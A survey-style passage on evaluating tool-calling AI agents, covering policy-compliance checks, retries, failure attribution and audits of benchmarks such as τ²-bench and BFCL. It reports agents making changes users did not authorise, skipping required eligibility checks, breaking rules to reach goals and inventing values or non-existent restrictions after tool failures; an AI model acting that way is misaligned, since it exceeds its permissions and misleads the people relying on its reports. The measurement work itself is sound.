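A program can check some rules without a judge, particularly those about which calls the agent must make and in what order. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates such checks automatically from written manuals. For each scenario, GPT-5.4 writes a list of checks, such as "the agent must look up the stock before it orders a purchase", and separately writes a formal model of the same passage of the manual. A logic solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that satisfy the checks but violate the model, or the reverse. Each disagreement points to an error in one of the two, which a model repairs before the solver tries again. The researchers inspected every scenario that passed and kept 285, in six domains that include τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom policies.

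Six models attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks in total.

| Reason for the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call with the right arguments | 58% |
| The agent never made a call on which an ordering rule depends | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent satisfied none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

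The first two rows together account for 76% of the failures. Nearly all the tools that agents most often neglected were lookups, such as retrieving an item's details or checking stock. The first row also includes agents that called the right tool with the wrong arguments, so "missing" is slightly too strong.

In one retail task, a customer asks to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and it changed nothing. It passed all five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order, immediately submitted the change, and failed every time. Each such mistake fails several checks, for the skipped lookups as well as the forbidden change, so the 10,895 failures come from a smaller number of mistakes.

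MANTRA doesn't test whether the agent reached the right outcome, so its results don't show how many of these runs a benchmark like τ-bench would have passed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) comes closer to showing this, using a measure from *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026). The measure covers only runs that passed and counts the successful changes to records that the agent made without a lookup required by the policy. For an ordinary ReAct agent, the share of such changes was 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks.

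In each of those runs the customer was entitled to the change, or the final check would have failed. But the agent hadn't confirmed this, and an agent that never checks eligibility will eventually meet a customer who isn't eligible. A benchmark that scores only outcomes could catch careless agents by including more ineligible customers. This would work only for the rules its designers think of testing, and they would need a separate task for every way a skipped check can matter. Checking the agent's calls reveals the omission in any run, even when the customer is eligible.

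The stated policy is not always the best guide to good service. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in τ²-bench's airline policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation counted this as a failure.

How much the user spells out also affects whether an agent follows the rules. In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a regulation and a request that left out the safety steps, and asked for a program that called the right tools. To pass, a program had to reach the right final state and obey the regulation. GPT-5 passed 75% of smart-home tasks when the request listed the ordinary steps in order, but 28% when it stated only the goal. Some failing programs reached the goal by breaking a rule, which Song and colleagues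 call unsafe success.

### Doing the task and something else

Agents can also break rules by doing more than the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of authorised changes, which a program compares with the changes the agent made. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage is allowed to send the reply but not to comment on the internal ticket.

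Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to meet, so every run on them counts as meeting it. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1%. Over all tasks, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

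### Does a repaired error matter?

That benchmark ignores lookups and failed calls, while prefix executability lowers a run's score for its first rejected call, even if that call did no harm. In effect, researchers disagree about whether an error the agent has corrected should count against it.

There is a strong case for ignoring a failed call that the agent later corrects if the call only reads information. An agent that searches for a contact with a badly formatted number, gets an error and searches again delays its user by a second or two. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in agents' tools and found that a timeout or a corrupted result added only about half a step to the average run, while a renamed argument added 1.85 steps. Of the faults tested, only the complete loss of a tool clearly reduced the share of runs that ended in the right state. Penalising every correction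 would also favour agents that avoid trying anything uncertain.

The study judged recovery by the state of the environment, which limits these results. An agent that reads a corrupted price and repeats it to the customer leaves the environment intact, so the study counts it as recovered.

Agents also fail more often when they don't recover from every error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably cause both more failures and more errors that agents don't recover from, so the gap overstates how much recovery helps.

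Repair becomes risky when a call spends money or changes records. Suppose `cancel_booking` cancels B-417 and refunds 40 euros, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees a timeout and sends the call again. If the booking system doesn't recognise the repetition, it may refund another 40 euros. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested adding software around the agent that checks whether the first attempt took effect before allowing a second. The check significantly reduced duplicate effects in every setting tested, while task success stayed high.

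The check itself can give a wrong result. In the simulated tools of *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a new post on one social network can take up to three minutes to appear in the list of posts. An agent that checks the list too soon won't find the post and will publish it again.

Another safeguard is an idempotency key, an identifier the agent attaches to a request so that the server carries it out only once, however often it arrives. The agent has to reuse the same key when it retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time. Not retrying is also risky, because the first attempt may have failed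 and left the task undone.

Rezaeian and colleagues justify their measure partly by pointing to such damage, arguing that the position of the first error matters most where calls trigger payments or change lasting records. But executability measures this damage poorly. It treats a mistyped search and a refused payment alike. A duplicate refund also counts as executable if the server accepts it, so an evaluator worried about duplicate refunds has to count them directly.

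## How can a failure be traced to one level?

Separate scores help a team choose what to fix, but a low score at one level does not show that fixing that level would help much. Suppose a booking assistant fails 40 of 100 cancellation requests. In 10 of the failures, it chooses the right booking but writes `id` where the schema requires `booking_id`. In another 10, it uses the right field name but chooses the wrong booking. The remaining 20 have both faults.

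A validator rejects 30 of these calls, so three quarters of the failures appear to be schema errors. Correcting the field name would rescue only 10 of those 30 tasks, because in the other 20 the assistant would then cancel the wrong booking. Making the assistant choose the right booking, without correcting the field name, would rescue a different 10, the ones whose calls the validator accepts. Rescuing all 40 requires both repairs.

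An error can also appear later than its cause. If the assistant wrongly picks a tool for cancelling subscriptions, its arguments will be wrong too, even though it may have understood the customer's request. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore disturbs one stage at a time, such as the tool's description or its output, and traces a wrong argument back to the earliest stage that could explain it. Across seven models, disturbing the tools' output did the most damage.

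An evaluator can test whether a suspected part caused a failure by replacing it with one known to be good. The reference tools in Tool-Genesis serve this purpose, as do correct histories supplied step by step. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* tests tool choice this way. Restricting five agents to the tools they needed on 427 MCP-Atlas tasks brought only modest gains, and many failures remained in later stages, such as writing the request or using the evidence. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), agents received a suggestion at each point about which tool was correct. Most of their remaining argument errors, and all their errors about when to call a tool, occurred where the suggestion was correct.

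### Recording the first failed check

The cheapest diagnosis is to run several checks in order and record the first one that fails. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, built an evaluator of this kind, called TAAG, which makes three checks without consulting a reference call:

1. The tool's name appears in the list shown to the model.
2. The call has every required field, with no extra or misspelled ones.
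3. The user's request supports the values. Text has to appear in the request, and a number has to match a number in it.

The researchers took single-call requests from BFCL and two other collections, then mixed the right tool with randomly chosen ones. The lists ranged from 5 to 3,000 tools, although those for BFCL stopped at 500. Six open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer made the calls. The share of calls that passed all three checks fell steeply on the longer lists:

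| Source of requests | Up to 50 tools | 100 tools or more |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.626 | 0.091 |
| Glaive | 0.654 | 0.244 |
| Tool-Call-Data | 0.649 | 0.133 |

Failures also moved to earlier checks as the tool list grew. With short lists, more of the failing calls reached the check on values, while with long lists the models more often gave no tool name or one not in the list. Garimella and colleagues attribute this to competition between the many tools in the prompt.

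A more mundane explanation is that the software running the models cut the prompts off at 8,192 tokens, which the token counts make almost certain. In many cases, the part it removed probably included the right tool. With 100 tools or more, the single-attempt prompts for BFCL and Tool-Call-Data averaged exactly 8,192 tokens, with no variation. The Glaive prompts averaged 8,184, although some of those lists had 3,000 tools, which would leave fewer than three tokens for each schema.

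The pass rates fit this explanation. On BFCL requests, the rate fell gradually from 0.718 with 5 tools to 0.604 with 40, then dropped to 0.272 with 50. On Glaive requests, it was about the same with 3,000 tools (0.268) as with 100 (0.238), which would be strange if each added tool made the choice harder. TAAG may have been right about where the calls failed even if the cause was a software setting. In that case, training the model to choose tools better would not address the cause.

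### What fifteen attempts improved

In another condition, the models had up to 15 attempts at each request and received only the word "No" after a call that failed a check. The average TAAG pass rate rose from 0.438 to 0.586, but agreement with the reference call, measured by F1, rose only from 0.511 to 0.540.

The loop stops as soon as a call passes TAAG, so extra attempts raise the pass rate almost automatically, but they raise F1 only if the accepted call is also the right one. The pass rate rose by 0.148 and F1 by 0.029. Although the two are not quite the same kind of measure, the gap suggests that many of the repaired calls passed the check without matching the reference. On BFCL requests, the share of calls naming a listed tool rose from 0.659 to 0.990, but that share includes calls that name the wrong tool from the list.

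More specific feedback had a similar effect. When Garimella and colleagues told the models which requirement a call had broken, as well as which check it had failed, the pass rate on BFCL requests rose by a further 0.117 on average, while F1 fell by 0.017. A team that scored repairs with the same diagnostic checks that guided them would report considerable progress despite the lower F1.

A call can pass all the checks and still differ from the reference. In one request, a user asks for a new random password. The reference call is `generate_random_password` with a length of 12, but the request contains no numbers. TAAG ignores numerical values in that case, so a length of 4 would pass too. The ten-tool version of the list also includes `generate_password`, which takes no arguments. Calling it would presumably pass every check and fail to match the reference, although the user would still get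 a password.

Checking values by their wording can also reject correct calls. The customer who writes "cancel my Friday booking" never mentions B-417, which the application supplied, so TAAG would reject both B-417 and B-418. If the customer wrote "cancel B-417 but keep B-418", both calls would pass because both identifiers would be in the request. Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that the check can penalise paraphrases and values the model has properly inferred from context. In a longer run, an agent gets many of its values from earlier tool results, so an evaluator would at least have to search those as well as the request.

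### Running the malformed calls anyway

Verma's totals don't show how many of Qwen3-8B's malformed calls were otherwise correct. An evaluator can find out by accepting a call despite its format error and running it. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* with simulated tools, including ones for heating, navigation and calendars. The test has 2,748 requests, each needing one to six calls, and a request succeeds only if the executed actions match the reference actions exactly.

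The researchers rewrote the tools' schemas in 31 ways that changed how a model must write its calls but not what the calls could do. The most drastic version merges all the tools in a domain into one, called `execute`, and moves the choice of tool into an argument. These two calls ask for the same action:

```json
{"name": "set_thermostat",
 "arguments": {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 21}}

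{"name": "execute",
 "arguments": {"operation": "set_thermostat",
               "set_thermostat::zone": "upstairs",
               "set_thermostat::mode": "heat",
               "set_thermostat::temperature": 21}}
```

Only the second call is valid under the merged schema. Normally the software rejects the first and returns an error, so the model can try again. For the comparison, the software instead executed any off-schema call as the original action it decoded to. Liu and colleagues call the resulting change in success the schema-form gap.

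| Model | Success with original tools | Success with one merged tool | Gain from executing off-schema calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 69 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 38 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 15 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 2 points at most |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 2 points at most |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 7% and the 69 points add up to 76%, almost the same as its success with the original tools, so nearly all of its loss came from how it wrote the calls. The Qwen3 models typically kept calling tools such as `set_thermostat` by their original names, which still appear inside the merged schema. A separate test supports this diagnosis: forcing only the first call of each run to fit the merged schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success from 7% to 74%.

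The 69 points apply to this one schema. Most other rewritings had much smaller gaps, and the two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma gained no more than 2 points on any of them. The newer Qwen models had little to gain on the merged schema because they had adapted to it. Gemma failed every request, but forcing its first call into the right form raised its success from 0% to 50%. Forgiving its format errors rescued almost no requests, because Gemma tended to loop until it ran out of turns without committing an action, which left the software no malformed call to decode. A low rescue rate normally points to a deeper problem, but it can also mean that a format problem stopped the model from making a call at all.

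Executing off-schema calls instead of rejecting them sometimes lowered the score. With the tools merged by class, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points lower when the software executed these calls. A rejected call gives the model an error message and another try, while an executed one may have already done the wrong thing. It therefore matters whether the evaluator rescores saved runs or runs the agent again, because the model continues differently after a result than after an error. The paper describes its comparison as rescoring in some places and as rerunning in others.

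The method also works only if the malformed call has one clear meaning. Software can translate `id` into `booking_id` if the tool has only one identifier. If the call contains no identifier, the software would have to choose the booking itself, and the score would then partly measure the software.

### Planting a result that the model would not guess

TAAG and the schema-form gap both cover only the call itself. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) examines what the model does around it, using 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Of these, 750 require a tool. The other 250 are control questions that the model should answer directly, such as how dollar-cost averaging works.

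For the questions that need a tool, Soni planted tool results that contradict what a model probably remembers. For example, a model might remember a share price of about $180, while the tool returns $247.83. If the model answers $247.83, the number must have come from the tool, but if it answers $180 after a successful call, it ignored the result. The model first decides whether to call a tool, then writes its answer in a separate step with the tools switched off. A rule-based program and two LLM judges label each run by majority vote.

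| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented facts after the call | Called a tool on control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
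| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have nearly the same success rate, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results about eight times as often, while Qwen skipped the tool more often. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the result in about 38% of the runs where it had one.

That model was marked as skipping the tool on a fifth of the questions that needed one, but it probably did not hold back that often, since it called a tool on 98.4% of the questions that needed none. The discrepancy may be due to the judges' instructions, which told them to count a run as a skip if the model called one of the other eight tools instead of the expected one, or if the software could not execute its call. The "skipped" column therefore mixes decisions not to use a tool with wrong choices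 of tool and broken formatting, which need different repairs. Soni left two models out of the main table because they never produced an executable call, and suspects that the parser was partly to blame for one of them, Mistral-7B.

### Taking the tool away

Soni never ran the questions without the tools, so could only assume what the model would have answered from memory. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They had each of 14 models answer every question three times without a tool. They then gave the model a tool whose results they had altered, and counted how often it adopted the false result on questions it had answered correctly at least twice.

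When tools returned plausible false results, the models gave those results as answers to questions they could answer correctly without a tool. This happened on 56.4% of such questions for web search, 26.8% for summaries from another model and 33.5% for code execution. GPT-5.4 nano got 93.6% of the arithmetic right by itself, but gave the false result on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a doctored search. Because the same model was right without the tool, these errors can be attributed to the false result and the model's reliance on it, not to a lack of knowledge.

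The two benchmarks score the same behaviour in opposite ways. A model that always repeats what the tool returns would score very well on Soni's test, whose finance prompt describes the tool's result as ground truth, and very badly on Yang and colleagues' test. Soni's rule is sensible for a share price, which changes daily, but not for the name of a dog that flew in 1957. A label such as "ignored the result" describes what the model did, but whether that is a fault depends on whether the result was credible.

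A failure after the call can also originate in the tool. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call a tool and then returned a result it could not use. In 14.1% of runs, the model either stated a value that the result did not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist. It did this in 45.3% of runs where the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and in none where the tool reported an error. A team could fix much of this by correcting the tool's status messages. Instructing the model to first declare whether retrieval had succeeded cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%.

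Comparing runs with and without a tool is informative only if the agent used the tool in one set of runs and had no access to it in the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so both sets of runs received the same treatment. The evaluator should remove such tasks before seeing which set did better, since removing them afterwards can bias the result.

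Even a sound comparison does not show which step went wrong. To find out, specialists for *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) read the records of 247 cases in which using tools had made an answer worse. They attributed 118 to how the model combined the evidence, 62 to the choice of action, 41 to misreading a result and 26 to endless deliberation. These categories rest on the specialists' judgement.

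### What each method can attribute

| Method | What it can attribute | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Record the first failed check (Garimella and colleagues) | The first rule that a call breaks | The checks are accurate, and an earlier failure is not hiding the one that matters |
| Forgive one error and run the call (Liu and colleagues) | The failures that disappear when only that error is forgiven | The faulty call exists and has one clear meaning |
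| Plant an unexpected result (Soni) | Whether the answer follows the result | The model would not have given that value anyway, and ought to trust the tool |
| Compare runs with and without the tool (Yang and colleagues) | Whether the tool changed the answer | The runs differ in nothing else, and the agent used the tool |

The methods work best in combination. In the example of 40 failed cancellations, 30 fail first at the schema check, but only 10 of those succeed when the field name is forgiven. The other 20 have another fault behind the first, a count that neither method gives alone. Recording the first failed check needs only saved runs, so a team can do it for every run and keep the more expensive tests for the levels where most failures surface.

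None of these methods reveals much about when a long run went wrong. *Before the Fall* proposes restarting the agent many times from a point partway through a failed run and comparing its failure rate with the rate from the beginning. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time from a fresh start but 90% when it resumes after its fourth call. Something in those four calls made failure much more likely, and restarting after each of them in turn would show which one. If the agent already fails 90% of the time from the start, the search should begin with the model, the tools or the instructions. Restarting requires an environment that the evaluator can return to an earlier state, which is easy with a simulated booking system and rarely possible with a real one.

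## How often is the evaluator itself wrong?

A gap between two levels can also come from a faulty check at one of them. Suppose a booking agent makes the right call in 80 of 100 tasks and completes all 80. Let t be the share of tasks that the agent really completes, f the share of those successes that the evaluator fails, and p the share of real failures that it passes. Then:

```
reported score = t × (1 − f) + (1 − t) × p
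```

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator wrongly fails 10% of the successes and wrongly passes 5% of the failures. The evaluator then reports 72 + 1, or 73, successes. A developer who compares 80% functional correctness with 73% task success would look for a fault in what the agent does after its call, but the evaluator's errors account for the whole gap.

### Ninety-two wrong verdicts in 496 runs

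In an audit of four benchmarks, Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the official verdicts on 496 runs with those of expert reviewers. The verdicts differed on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Model | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
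| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Three reviewers read the full record of each run, including the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final reply, then settled their disagreements. This took 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average.

Only one model ran on each benchmark, so the rates reflect the model as well as the evaluator. An evaluator can wrongly fail a run only if the run succeeded, so there are few chances for this error when the model rarely succeeds. The lower rate for τ²-bench may be partly due to the different model.

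The audit reports the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, where the evaluator failed eight successful runs and passed three unsuccessful ones. These errors partly cancel, so correcting all 11 would raise the score by only five runs in 112, or 4.5 percentage points.

### A correct total that failed and an inactive agent that passed

In one of the false failures, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The final database was right and all five expected calls matched, but the run failed because the reply did not contain the string "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. The recorded answer was wrong, so a more flexible text comparison would not have helped.

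In one of the false passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged and no other check required a return. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why no change was expected. If the shop's policy ruled out the returns, the agent was right to leave the records alone and its only mistake was the transfer. Otherwise, the answer key was wrong.

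Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of these tasks involve a request that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing. An empty agent costs almost nothing to run, and its score shows how much credit a benchmark gives for inaction. Zhu and colleagues also checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had tasks that were impossible or open to shortcuts, and seven had checks that did not reliably indicate success.

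### Two states that differ in a comma

According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), BFCL checks after each turn that every public attribute of the simulated system equals its counterpart in a copy on which the reference calls have run. For example, if a booking system stores the reason for a cancellation, and the reference wrote "customer request" but the model wrote "Customer request.", the turn fails even though the model cancelled the right booking.

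Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 50 of these conversations. The evaluator marked 25 as failures, and in 20 of those the stated reason was a state mismatch. Some of the 20 were real failures, such as a missing action. Others came from punctuation, from fields irrelevant to the task, or from the evaluator stopping before the agent could correct itself on a later turn. The researchers don't report how many were of each kind, and a developer can't tell from the label "state mismatch" alone whether the agent or the check needs repair.

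BFCL's response check, which looks for the results of the reference calls, can also wrongly fail a model. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to find a recent support ticket. The reference call fetches the ticket by its number, but the model fetched the user's list of tickets, which included it.

Single-call scores have similar errors. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of choosing a model for each request, lists nested arguments that BFCL's tree matching wrongly rejects. It also corrects reference calls in ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational items. GPT-5 flagged doubtful entries, and a person decided on each.

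### A decision that BFCL does not score

Two of BFCL's four multi-turn categories contain a turn on which the model should ask a question, because the user has left out a necessary value or the required tool is missing. For example, the user might ask to buy shares without naming the company. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the checker skips this turn because the reference has no calls to compare against. A model therefore gets no credit for asking and loses nothing on that turn if it guesses a company and places an order, although the order may cause a mismatch later. If the model asks again on the next turn, the scripted user doesn't reply, and the item fails because the model made no call.

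Each of these items is paired with a version in which the information is present. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to measure whether models act at the right time. Their decision accuracy averages how often the model attempts a call that changes something when the request is complete and how often it refrains when the request is incomplete. A model that always acts scores 50%, as does one that always asks.

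| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Refrains when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest decision accuracy of the seven models tested but the second-lowest official score on the same items. Its lead in decision accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but its low official score doesn't indicate poor judgement about when to act. When Liu and Han added an instruction not to ask questions, GPT-5.4's official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in decision accuracy.

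BFCL's developers checked these turns but removed the check eight days later, saying they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. That is reasonable to measure, but these categories were designed to test a different ability. Liu and Han also confirmed 31 faulty items by hand.

### Twenty-three scores for the same set-up

The audit also measured how much LiveMCPBench's scores vary between runs, which is a different problem from a wrong answer key. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

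For each task, a language model writes a list of key points from the task's text, and an LLM judge then decides whether the run satisfies them. The model writes a new list every time, so the judge can apply stricter criteria to the same behaviour in one run than in another. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one the LiveMCPBench paper recommends.

If each task were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be:

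```
√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points
```

Scores would vary less between runs if the agent reliably passed or reliably failed some tasks. The real scores varied about as much as if a weighted coin had decided every task. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. A ten-point lead based on one run of each model is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

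The judge does not account for all of this variation, because the agent also started afresh each time and may have done better work in some runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their reruns mix the two sources. An evaluator could separate them by saving one set of runs and having the judge score it repeatedly with fixed key points, which would show the judge's own variation. Rewriting the key points for the same runs would add the variation in the criteria, and any further variation in the full reruns would come from the agent.

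### Fixed checks before the judge

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose Tool-Veritas, a benchmark in which the LLM judge can't overrule a failed state check. They ran six models on its 70 tasks and had reviewers read the results. The benchmark and the reviewers agreed on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and the benchmark wrongly failed the other 19.

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas (of 70) | Passed by reviewers (of 70) |
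|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers passed 365 of the 420 runs. An evaluator that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time, as often as MCP-Atlas did in the audit. Tool-Veritas rejected all 55 runs that the reviewers rejected, which is better evidence of its accuracy.

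Even a few errors can distort a comparison if they affect some models more than others. Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-4o mini by eight tasks in the benchmark's scores but by only two in the reviewers' judgments, which also have MiniMax-M3 tied with Sonnet.

The judge had very little influence on these results, rejecting only two of the 348 runs that passed the fixed checks and leaving 346. The experiment therefore supports checking the end state on tasks designed to allow it, but provides little evidence about other requests. The comparison of 95.5% with the four audited benchmarks' agreement rates is also not controlled, as Vaghasiya and colleagues note, because the tasks and most of the models differ.

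### How reliable is the audit?

Two of the audit's four researchers work at CoreThink AI and the other two are at Stanford, and all four are presenting their own benchmark as a remedy. They don't fully explain how they selected the runs, including why they reviewed 89 from MCP-Atlas, which has 1,000 tasks. In one passage, they refer to reviewing "flagged" runs. If runs were flagged because their verdicts looked suspicious, the error rates would be too high. They also don't say whether the reviewers knew the official verdicts or how often they disagreed with each other. The $708 case is listed under τ²-bench's retail part, although flight reservations belong to the airline part, so at least one label is wrong. The researchers have promised to release the records, which would let others check these points.

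Three of the four also worked on *Forethought*, which presents CoreThink's own tool-calling system. *Forethought* reports a human review of BFCL that likewise involved three annotators and about 89 hours. Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the annotators were independent of the system's development. The review raised the scores of models using Forethought by 14.5 to 26 points, and those of models prompted directly by 5 to 18.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought scored 73.0% before the review, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 77.0%, and 91.5% afterwards, ahead of Opus at 85.5%.

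The annotators inspected only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise scores. The published scores imply about 1,740 failed BFCL runs. If the 89 hours went entirely to these runs, each got about three minutes. Bhat and colleagues sensibly treat the official scores as their main results. The 20% error rate for BFCL is probably best treated as a rough estimate from people with a stake in the result.

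### Other audits and what the benchmark makers changed

Other teams have found the same kinds of fault. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. One answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the customer had not changed or cancelled the booking as the policy demands. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They tested three models on the original and corrected versions:

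| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Retail, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 78.9% | 77.1% → 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 72.1% | 73.3% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% → 58.5% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last to first on them. The corrected answer keys account for only part of the rise, because the team also added missing details to the customers' instructions, which had been too vague in 31 of the 50 tasks. The team's own safeguard, which makes an agent ask for confirmation before it changes a record, also proved less useful after the corrections. It raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones.

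Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and offers a version without them. In the τ³-Bench release of March 2026, Barres and colleagues at Sierra adopted fixes from Amazon's audit and from Anthropic that corrected expected actions and removed ambiguities. That release came before the July audit. If Vaghasiya and colleagues ran an older version, some of the 11 errors they found may already have been fixed.

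The most carefully designed of these audits, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used a fixed procedure to sample 150 failed runs from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models labelled all the runs, and two groups of people labelled 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. None of them saw the others' labels. Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 of these the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was broken, for instance because it required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench.

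The 15.3% can't be compared directly with the 18.5% in the July audit because the denominators differ. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they could not find false passes. For an agent that fails half its tasks, their rate would amount to less than 8% of all runs.

Errors do not always change rankings. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, announced repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the instructions specified one database query language but the tests required another. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A broken task that every agent fails lowers all their scores equally, so it does not affect their order. In the airline part of τ-bench, however, the faults lowered GPT-5's score far more than Qwen3's, which changed the order.

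### When the simulated tool is at fault

All these reviews assume that the benchmark's tools do what they report. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 34 record-changing tools from four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. One is in `refuel_data`, a tool in the telecom part of τ²-bench. According to its description, a phone line must be active before the agent can add data to it, but the code that enforces this is switched off. In a test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. No reference solution in τ²-bench triggers this defect, so it probably affects few current scores.

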